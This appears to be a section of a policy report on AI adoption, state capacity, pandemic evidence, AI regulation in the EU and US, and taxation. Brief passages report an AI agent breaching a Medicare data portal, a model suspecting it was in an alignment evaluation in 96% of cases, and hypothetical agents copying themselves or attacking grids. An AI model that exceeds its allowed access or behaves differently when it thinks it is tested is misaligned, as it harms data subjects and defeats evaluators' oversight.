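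In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, up from 17.8% in the first. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (*Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ*, 2026). The average was 28.8% in the mostly rich Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告*, 2026).

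Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the gap at 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 and 12.1 points in early 2026, and it reached 12.6 points in the second quarter. But the ratio of Northern to Southern use hardly changed over that period, rising from 1.75 to 1.78. Because the North started higher, the gap in percentage points would widen even if use grew at the same percentage rate in both, so these figures are weak evidence for the divergence that Nagar and Eaves predict.

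Anthropic measures how much people use its Claude models rather than how many people use them. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The index covers only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers and which Anthropic does not offer in China.

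Anthropic calculated from the same data that countries with 1% more GDP per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would have about five times the use per person. Anthropic's January 2026 report concluded that GDP per person still explained uneven adoption well (Anthropic, 2026). *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the company's data and found that this does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income is therefore a good guide to the difference between Canada and Nigeria, but a poor one among middle-income countries. Governance could explain more of the variation there, but so could language, industry and other differences.

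Counting users is also becoming less informative. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that AI agents carry out with little human input. A firm that runs agents all night may get more from AI than a thousand people who only ask it simple questions.

### Countries above and below their income line

The table lists Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 and approximate GDP per person at market exchange rates. The South African figure is from the trade publication IT-Online.

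| Economy | Working-age people using AI | Rank among 147 economies | GDP per person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 1 | $50,000 |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 2 | $91,000 |
| Norway | 48.6% | 3 | $87,000 |
| France | 47.8% | 5 | $46,000 |
| Spain | 44.2% | 6 | $35,000 |
| Hungary | 32.2% | 19 | $23,000 |
| United States | 31.3% | 21 | $86,000 |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 22 | $72,000 |
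| South Africa | 23.1% | 46 | $6,000 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 48 | $32,000 |

Denmark is usually at or near the top of international rankings for honest and effective government, while Hungary ranks among the worst in the European Union for corruption. Yet a slightly larger share of people use AI in Hungary than in Denmark, which is about three times as rich. Japan has a far more effective government than South Africa and about five times its income, but it ranked two places lower in AI use. If good government strongly increased AI use, such cases should be rare.

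The UAE is the clearest case on the other side. It is well ahead of the United States in AI adoption despite a lower income, and its government has promoted AI for years. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* credits the leading countries' early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that the country has run an AI summer camp for seven years, and that about 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Microsoft is not a neutral judge of the UAE's policies, since it invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, but its explanation is plausible. If it is right, the quality that matters is state capacity rather than accountability, because voters cannot remove the UAE's rulers.

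Another explanation is that the UAE and Singapore are small, urban and full of foreign professionals, and such places use a lot of AI under any government. Washington DC uses Claude 3.82 times as much as its share of the US population would suggest, and Anthropic found that states with more computer and mathematical workers use Claude more. DC and the states share a federal government, so its quality cannot explain the differences between them.

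Better AI products can also change a country's position much faster than its institutions change. The share of South Koreans using AI rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, more than in any other country. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages. In Japan, where use rose by 34%, models had gone from about 51% accuracy on professional exams to over 90%. Both countries already had good schools, fast internet and competent officials, which may be why people took up the better models so quickly. But the improvements that set off the growth came largely from American companies.

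Anthropic's slope allows a rough check on India, Nigeria and Singapore. Suppose that Canadians use Claude exactly as much as their income predicts. The prediction for any other country is then:

predicted score = 2.9 × (GDP per person / Canada's GDP per person)^0.7

| Country | Actual score | Score predicted from income |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| India | 0.27 | 0.36 |
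| Nigeria | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Canada may itself be above or below the line. That would move all the predictions up or down together but would not change how the countries compare.

By this measure, income accounts for most of Singapore's lead over Canada. The lead is larger on Microsoft's measure, the share of people who use AI, which is 63.4% in Singapore and 37.3% in Canada. One possible reason is that the Singaporean government's training programmes have brought in many occasional users, who raise the number of people using AI more than they raise total use.

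Nigerians use Claude about as much as their income predicts. Bad government may be one reason Nigeria is poor, but these data cannot show that. India's government is more effective than Nigeria's on the World Bank's measure, yet Indians use Claude less than their income predicts.

Whether India looks like a fast adopter also depends on the measure. It accounts for 5.8% of all Claude use, second only to the United States, but Anthropic describes this use as concentrated in parts of the population. India is the world's largest exporter of IT services, so it has many programmers who could use Claude heavily, while more than two fifths of its workers are in farming and have much less reason to use it. Public engineering colleges helped create the IT industry, which fits Ding's argument about skill infrastructure, but the state did much less to prepare the rest of the population.

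### Whether firms get beyond experiments

The argument for capable states is mainly about deeper uses of AI, so data on firms test it better than counts of chatbot users do. The most direct support comes from *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact*, by the Milken Institute, an American think tank. It takes surveys by Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services of how many businesses in each country had gone beyond basic uses of AI, and compares them with Milken's own index of how attractive countries are to investors.

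The index's score for institutions correlated at 0.85 with deeper use, accounting for about 72% of the variation between countries. About a fifth of firms had built AI into their core work in Belgium, Ireland and Britain, which have some of the highest institutional scores, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland, which score lower. Transparency and public governance were most closely related to deeper use. The share of firms using AI at all was strongly associated with the index's score for financial services, especially access to finance. This roughly fits the view that state capacity matters, which would predict that firms with money can try AI but need good institutions around them to build their work on it.

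However, the comparison has only about 18 countries. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.94. More importantly, it does not control for income, and Belgium, Ireland and Britain are all richer than Greece and Poland. How much this matters depends on how closely income tracks the other two measures. If income has the same correlation, r, with both institutions and deeper use, the correlation that remains after controlling for income is:

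(0.85 − r²) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0.8, the remaining correlation is 0.58, which would still be substantial. If r is 0.9, it is only 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 18 countries. Worldwide, Hanson and Sigman's capacity scores correlate with income at about 0.8, but in a sample this small the correlation could easily be higher.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from Britain's Productivity Institute, deal with differences between countries more carefully. They studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025, using a Eurostat survey that asks firms with at least ten workers about seven kinds of AI. They looked separately at firms that had adopted any of these and at firms that used at least three, which they call extensive adoption. In simplified form, their model is:

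adoption = obstacles + skills and organisation + (national policy × industry's exposure to it) + workforce age + country, industry and year effects + error

The exposure term makes it possible to compare industries within the same country. If strict dismissal rules discourage firms from adopting AI, for example, the effect should be larger in industries with high annual turnover than in those where workers stay for decades. The country effects remove anything that raises or lowers adoption equally across an economy.

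Industries that had invested more in computer training and good organisation before the period studied adopted more AI, as did those with more support for innovation. Adoption was lower where digital markets were heavily regulated and where regulation limited competition among important suppliers, such as energy and communications companies. It was also lower in industries with high staff turnover where rules on hiring and firing were rigid. Among the obstacles that firms reported, costs and legal or ethical worries became less closely related to adoption over time, while poor data, missing expertise and incompatible systems became more so. Cette and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is uncertain here, because firms may notice that they lack experts only once they start using AI.

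These results show that policy matters, but they provide little evidence about governance quality itself. The country effects absorb everything that affects all industries in a country alike, including the government's general honesty and competence. The policies in the model don't measure governance quality either, because a capable state can have any of them, good or bad.

### Readiness indexes and circular evidence

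Many claims about governance and AI rest on readiness indexes instead of data on use. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, looks for countries that are better prepared for AI than their economic structure would suggest. Mandon measures structure by economic complexity, meaning the range and sophistication of what a country exports and researches. The method has two steps:

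1. Predict each country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index from its economic complexity, giving more weight to countries with more people.
2. Select countries that beat their predicted score and are also above both the average and the median for their income group.

The selected countries include Singapore, Denmark, Japan and New Zealand among rich countries, Malaysia and Kazakhstan among upper-middle-income ones, and India, Ghana and Rwanda among poorer ones. Mandon finds that regulation and ethics are consistently among the strongest drivers of their success, and takes this as a sign that institutions are important.

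But regulation and ethics, which include the strength of governance, are one of the four parts of the IMF's index, so a country that does well on them will tend to do well on the whole index even if governance has no effect on how people use AI. If the four parts were unrelated and varied equally between countries, each would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the total, because it would account for a quarter of the total's variance. The real parts are related, so the correlation will usually be higher.

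The index also measures preparedness rather than use. Denmark, Japan and Finland are among Mandon's successful countries, but in Microsoft's figures on AI use for early 2026, Denmark ranked 22nd, Japan ranked 48th and Finland was outside the top 25. India does better than expected on preparedness but worse than expected on Claude use per person.

Mandon also tested which of 67 historical, political and economic characteristics best predicted preparedness in 2023. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 all predicted higher scores, while frequent coups and revolutions predicted lower ones. This test mostly avoids the circularity, because AI policy cannot have caused conditions in 1960. The results give some support to the persistence model, at least up to the present, although health and education in 1960 also reflect how rich a country was.

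Another common defence of the indexes is that they agree with each other. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, compared the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index with four other sources, including the IMF's index, the UN's index of online government and figures for broadband subscriptions. The five sources scored 0.93 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 76% of the variation in them.

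Agreement among the indexes shows that they measure something similar, but not that they predict how much people use AI. Several of them include internet access, education or the quality of government, so they would agree even if none of them did. The 2023 readiness index, for example, has a section on government capability. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues test whether readiness and governance are correlated, using the UN index both as one of the five sources and as a measure of governance. They find a correlation and run checks that allow for the overlap, but readiness and governance are hard to separate when they share so many components.

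Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also followed countries from 2019 to 2023 to see whether higher readiness came before improvements in digital government and internet access. In a second test, they examined what changed after a country adopted its first national AI strategy. The effects in both tests were small and statistically uncertain, so the researchers claim only an association.

These weak results are only slight evidence against the view that capable states will do better. They concern whether AI readiness improves government, while the view depends on better government improving the use of AI. Five years is also a short time for institutions to change, and the UN publishes its index only every other year, so there was little change to detect. A more useful test would leave out the readiness indexes and check whether governance scores from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 predict deeper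 use of AI today among countries that had similar incomes at the time.

### Electricity, jobs and ownership

The quality of government may matter less than whether a country has what AI depends on, such as electricity and internet access. An essay on the blog Under Development makes this argument against the hope that AI will help poor countries as mobile phones and M-Pesa did. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Mobile broadband doesn't cover 13% of people there, and another 60% have coverage but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, an entry-level device that can connect to the internet costs about 99% of a month's income.

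Internet access accounts for a large part of the gap in Microsoft's data. In early 2026, AI use was 79% higher in the North than in the South, and 90.1% of people in the North had internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 30.5% of people with access in the North used AI, compared with 23.4% in the South, which reduces the gap to 30%. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates of AI use.

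People who do get online may find that AI works badly for them. A dermatology app's developers reported about 70% accuracy, mostly on light skin. When researchers tested the app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common condition in the test. Local data could help to fix this, but often nobody has digitised them. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, 5% kept patient records digitally and more than half still used paper.

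The mix of jobs also matters. AI currently raises productivity most in office work, but about 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in high-income ones. AI can therefore replace fewer workers in low-income countries, but it can also make fewer of them more productive. *Under Development* considers the objection that AI will soon do office work without people, so a poor country would not need an existing class of office workers. It responds that such AI would not need local workers either, so the income would go to the AI's owners.

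Very few countries are home to the owners of advanced AI. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI and own all fifty top-ranked models. The largest cloud companies may spend about $690 billion on AI in one year, far more than any poor country could afford.

Defenders of the governance view can reply that bad government is often the reason a country lacks electricity, internet access and good schools. Under Development itself describes the main constraints in most poor countries as political and structural. Nigeria is a major producer of oil and gas, yet tens of millions of its people have no electricity. Vietnam was very poor when its government began bringing electricity to the countryside, but the share of households with power rose from a few percent in 1975 to about 96% in 2009. Comparing only countries with equally good electricity,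 internet and schools would leave out much of what Vietnam's policy achieved.

Cette and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply in richer countries, where regulation that protects energy and communications companies from competition seems to hold back AI adoption in the industries that buy from them. Governments can also fund digital health records or lower the taxes that make phones and data expensive. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. A clinic may be unable to use AI because it has no electricity, and it may have no electricity because the power company is badly run.

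The reply is less convincing for jobs, because moving workers out of farming usually takes decades, and weaker still for ownership. Norway and Singapore have two of the world's most effective governments, but neither owns a leading model. The United States and China have very different political systems, but both have a huge domestic market, many engineers and enough capital to pay for data centres. Better administration is unlikely to give a smaller country these advantages, although a competent regulator could help local firms keep more of their gains by making it easy to switch between AI suppliers.

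## Whether capable states regulate AI and handle fast crises better

A technology takes decades to spread through an economy, so a government that gets a policy wrong usually has time to correct it. A dangerous AI system might leave it only weeks. No country has faced an AI emergency on that scale, and the closest test of how capable governments handle a fast, unfamiliar shock is the Covid-19 pandemic. Experts had rated most countries' readiness for a pandemic a few months before it began, so researchers can compare those ratings with how the countries fared.

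### Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths per capita than most other rich countries.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tested whether this was part of a general pattern. They used modelled estimates of infections and deaths that allow for weak testing and missing death records, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many infections each country would have had with an average climate, altitude, population density and income. For the share of infected people who died, they also adjusted for age, obesity and other health risks. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness,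 health care, government and society, one at a time, and checked whether the measures linked to those rates were also linked to people moving around less or getting vaccinated.

Neither the index nor a separate set of evaluations by the World Health Organization had a meaningful link to infections or to deaths among the infected. Countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government, where there was less corruption and, above all, where people trusted each other. If these links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by about 13%, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have cut them by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%).

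Trust could plausibly have effects this large because staying at home and wearing a mask depend on millions of private decisions that police cannot check. In middle-income and rich countries, both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccination rates, and lower corruption was associated with larger falls in people's movement.

But the 40% figure is probably too high. Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, so their estimate for trust between people includes the effects of anything that usually accompanies it, and such trust is strongly correlated with low inequality and low corruption. Trust may also be a result of competence. *Public health factors help explain cross country heterogeneity in excess death*, a 2023 modelling study, found that trust in a country's hospitals helped explain its death toll, perhaps because people trust hospitals that work.

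### Was the index really so bad?

Later studies partly support the index. One problem with the early verdicts was their timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Britain and the larger EU countries at several dates. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 they had fewer deaths (−0.55). The virus reached the busy travel hubs of western Europe first, so the early figures partly reflected bad luck, and by the later dates preparation had had more time to take effect.

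Counting was another problem, because a country that looks harder for cases finds more of them. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that rich countries recorded about 28% of their infections and 75% of their Covid deaths up to the end of 2021, compared with 0.45% and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. When they used estimates of all infections, including unrecorded ones, and held income constant, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9.1% fewer in the first 300. Deaths followed a similar pattern.

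This explains why studies of reported cases went wrong, but it doesn't explain the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who also used estimates of all infections, from the same research institute. The two teams controlled for different things. Bollyky and colleagues also required much stronger evidence to count a link as real, because they tested 28 measures and some would have looked important by chance. One of Ledesma's co-authors works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

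Income may account for much of the remaining relationship. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. They measured excess deaths, or deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends, which avoids the problem of undercounted Covid cases. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were examined separately, so it mainly reflected the difference between the two groups.

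Higher scores on two of the index's six parts still predicted fewer excess deaths in 2021 after Jang and colleagues adjusted for a country's level of development. The two parts were early detection and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness. This lends some support to the view that capable states do better, but the scores came from the index's 2021 edition, so they may partly reflect what governments built during the pandemic.

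The World Bank's governance indicators seem to do better than the index. In *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023) combined government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption into one factor because the four are closely correlated. Countries that scored higher on this factor had fewer excess deaths by the end of 2020, 2021 and 2022, while the voice and accountability indicator made no difference. Despite the title, these comparisons cover only 131 to 143 countries. A more serious problem is that wealth could explain the result, because the procedure for choosing control variables discarded GDP per person before the governance factor entered the model.

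China shows that a state can carry out one response very well and still be slow to replace it. It had the lowest estimated infection rate in Bollyky and colleagues' data, at about 1 per 1,000 people up to September 2021, compared with 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan. Its officials sealed off cities and tested millions of people in days. In 2022 the more contagious Omicron variant made this much harder to sustain. The government kept the policy for most of the year, then dropped it within weeks of protests in November. Many of the country's oldest citizens had not had a booster dose when the resulting wave came. By then, officials in Henan province had also used emergency tools for another purpose, switching people's health apps to red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits.

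### Europe's postponed rules

This kind of comparison is not yet possible for AI, because AI regulation has no outcome measure equivalent to excess deaths. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses the policies of seven countries and the EU in detail, but only as written. Written rules also differ for reasons other than state capacity. Japan could certainly collect fines, but its 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for companies. For now, the evidence consists of individual cases, and in each one it matters whether a government lacked skill, speed, legal power or the will to act.

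The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to how risky they are. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

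The legislators explain in the preamble that two kinds of preparation were late. The first was the technical standards that turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into something a company can test. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. These bodies are private associations whose expert committees work by consensus, so the Commission can't simply order them to hurry.

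The national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were late too. Member states had to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the process, found that by 17 June 2026 nine countries had appointed both of the authorities the law requires:

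| Progress by June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities appointed | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly done or proposed | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither appointed | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

These countries would rank very differently by quality of government. Sweden and the Netherlands were behind Hungary and Cyprus. Estonia, which Hammond treats as a model of digital government, had appointed nobody.

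This is partly because quick decisions can come from weak checks as well as from good administration. Hungary's government made its appointments by decree, while Germany's bill still had to pass both houses of parliament. But Denmark's parliament passed a law in time to take effect on deadline day, so democratic procedure doesn't fully excuse the others. Appointing an authority is also the easy part, and it reveals little about whether the authority's staff could audit a bank's lending model.

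Political will mattered as well. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, presented the postponement as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The EU can move quickly when its governments agree. The final regulation, which also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, came about eight months after the Commission's proposal. The main problem was therefore slow administrative work on a task that needed scarce technical skill, and pressure from business made delay more attractive than rushing to finish.

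Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Delay matters because, at the pace METR estimated, the length of the tasks AI can complete would double seven times in the 49 months from the Act's publication to August 2028. The legislators also ask the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent technical staff, which it will need because it alone supervises general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

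### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Federal policy rests largely on executive orders and agencies' existing powers, so a new president can quickly reverse it. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety.

By the summer of 2026 the same administration was controlling which models companies could release. An executive order in June set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on Lawfare called the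 result a de facto licensing system.

The government acted within days, while the EU was postponing rules it had passed two years earlier. But the government had no law written for the purpose, and export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. A licensing law would normally set out what a developer has to show, how long officials may take and how to appeal. Without one, a company can't be sure what will satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to the technology news site The Information.

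This makes it hard to judge how skilled the officials were. They may have prevented real harm in June, or they may have overreacted. The case is good evidence of state capacity in the narrow sense, because the government carried out what it decided, but much weaker evidence of governance quality.

### What governments can see

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an online portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

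Australia has one of the world's more effective governments, but its officials could not respond to a breach they didn't know about. Better monitoring of the portal might have revealed it, which would make this partly a problem of skill. A law could also have required AI companies to report such incidents by a short, strict deadline. Either measure would probably have cost much less than the general reforms that raise a country's capacity score. The three-month delay did little damage this time, but it would be far too long if an agent were copying itself or attacking a power grid.

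Britain has gone further than most countries in building the expertise to look for problems with AI early. In December 2026, its AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes good results hard to interpret.

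More money and better recruits would not fully solve this, because nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that detects signs of being tested. Ministers also set up the institute without the legal power to make companies hand over models or to block a release, so if it found something alarming, it would have to persuade the company or the government to act. Britain otherwise relies on existing regulators for each industry, which is more a political choice than an inability to write a broader law.

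### Safe or just quiet

Australia's late discovery shows a difficulty in comparing countries by their reported AI failures. A well-run country that reports few failures may have few, or it may be good at hiding them. Niu (2026) tries to test the second possibility in *The Chancellor Trap*.

The title refers to imperial China. Emperors had the final say, but they could not read every report from their huge territory, so they relied on people to sort and summarise them. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers for urgent military orders but gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, which gave them much of his power. Niu expects AI to take on a similar role in modern government. An official can approve a polished AI draft in a minute but might need a day to check the evidence behind it. Errors would then pass easily, and fewer would lead to public disputes.

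Niu looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu measured failure by whether the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. Capacity was measured by a 0-to-1 UN score for online public services. Comparing each country with itself over time, Niu found that a rise of 0.1 in the score went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

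The evidence is thin. The main result rests on 80 observations and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second version of the test passes that threshold, but it can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves 48 observations from six countries. Many of the incidents in the database also involve private products such as chatbots and driverless cars, and it is unclear why better online government services, such as tax forms, would reduce press reports of these incidents.

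Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish an absence of harm from a failure to report it, but argues that unreported harm is a real danger, citing two scandals in countries with excellent digital services. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Both scandals went on for years before the governments admitted the scale of the harm. Robodebt used crude income averaging, so a government can make this mistake without advanced AI.

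These cases are more persuasive than the regression. In both countries, the silence ended because courts, journalists and members of parliament forced the facts out. These checks are part of governance quality, and a state with the same computers but no free press might have kept going. Niu's proposed remedies also rely on scrutiny. For example, an AI system that prepares a case file would have to log the documents it left out, so that an auditor could look for a pattern.

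Covid-19 data had the opposite bias, because better-prepared countries found and recorded more of their cases. Capacity can make harm look larger or smaller, depending on whether officials are searching for it or have a reason to absorb it. Researchers could check official Covid figures against total deaths, but they have no such check for AI incidents, so a short list of failures is poor evidence that a country regulates AI well.

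### Who trusts their government to regulate AI

Trust seems to have mattered in the pandemic, so it might also matter for AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did, compared with 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

Attitudes to AI show a similar divide. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Many of the enthusiastic countries have weaker courts and more corruption than the nervous ones, but attitudes track the quality of institutions only loosely. Greece has weak institutions by western European standards and very little trust in AI, while the UAE has an effective government and much more trust in AI than the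 United States has.

The divide has several plausible causes. People judge AI against what they have now, and a chatbot's medical advice looks better to someone who lives hours from a doctor. Rich countries have more office workers who fear for their jobs. In fast-growing economies, many adults have seen new technology arrive with higher incomes. Some of the difference may come from the surveys. Online polls in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities, who have the most to gain from AI. People under an authoritarian government may also hesitate to criticise it to a stranger.

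High trust therefore doesn't show that a country regulates AI well. It may even reduce the pressure on a weak regulator, because people who assume someone is checking are less likely to complain.

Trust would probably also help less with AI than it did with Covid-19. Pandemic policy needed nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas most AI rules apply to companies, which regulators can inspect and fine. The exception is an emergency when a government has to ask people to stop using a popular product or ignore a convincing fake video of the president. Greece might struggle more there than its administrative scores suggest. But the pandemic evidence was strongest for trust between people, which survey questions about regulating AI do not measure.

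### What capacity scores predict when the problem is new

In the pandemic, capacity scores better predicted how countries performed on tasks that resembled a government's ordinary work. Da Silva and colleagues found that countries with better governance started vaccinating earlier, although rich countries had also bought most of the early doses. Advanced economies also kept the rest of their health systems running. Jang and colleagues found that, excluding official Covid deaths, deaths in those countries stayed close to normal, while the typical emerging economy had about 10% more than expected in 2020 and 2021. Some of that 10% will be unrecorded Covid deaths.

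The index scores did not predict well which countries would contain the virus in the first months, when governments had to act before they had a routine to follow. Recent experience with epidemics may have mattered more. Taiwan and Vietnam, which had both dealt with the SARS outbreak of 2003, were good at preventing infections up to September 2021. Vietnam did so with a far smaller budget than the countries at the top of the index.

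If AI follows the same pattern, capable states will have their clearest advantage once regulators know what to test for and can enforce it through inspections, record-keeping and fines. Before then, a high capacity score gives much less assurance. Sweden and Australia both score highly, but Sweden did not appoint its authorities on time, and Australia did not know that a government portal contained someone else's software. A forecaster should still expect Denmark to cope better with an AI emergency than Nigeria, partly because Denmark is rich. The scores are little help in comparing Denmark with France. It would be more useful to know which government hears about incidents quickly, has the legal power to stop a system and has rehearsed doing so.

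## Whether capable states can tax and share the gains

In the pandemic, capable states did best at routine tasks. Collecting taxes and paying benefits are among a government's most routine tasks, so these states should have an advantage in sharing the gains from AI. But AI could turn much of the wage income that tax offices are good at taxing into profits, many of them in other countries.

### Why AI strains taxes on wages

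Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and withhold the tax before paying workers. Employers have little reason to hide wages, since deducting them lowers their own taxable profits.

Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), a RAND brief. Wenger cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work. Lawyers, software developers and other well-paid workers would lose the most, and because they pay a large share of income tax, revenue could fall faster than hours worked.

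The size of the tax revenue loss would depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers can charge monopoly prices. Suppose a law firm replaces a lawyer who cost $200,000 a year. If the AI costs $150,000, much of the lost salary becomes the supplier's profit, which the government can tax, though at a lower rate. If competition pushes the price down to $5,000, the law firm keeps the saving or passes it on to clients as lower fees, which aren't subject to income tax. A national sales tax would recover some of the money when the clients spent it, but the United States doesn't have one.

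Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a more extreme case, in which AI and robots can do nearly all valuable work. They show that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP, approaches zero as the owners of capital receive nearly all income. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI's output, gives their formula as:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

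Here α is capital's share of income and ε is how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, taxes on wages can raise at most 50% of GDP, at a tax rate of 75%. If capital receives 80%, the maximum falls to 18% of GDP. At 95%, it is about 5%, which is too little to fund a modern welfare state even with perfect tax collection.

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), IMF head Georgieva sees no apparent effect of AI on the job market as a whole so far, but reports that employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Meanwhile, American companies' pre-tax profits rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026).

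### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption as wages shrink. A tax on spending reaches people whether they live on a salary, dividends or an inheritance. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at rate t / (1 + t). For example, a 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on each. If wages disappear, the part that falls on wealth still raises money.

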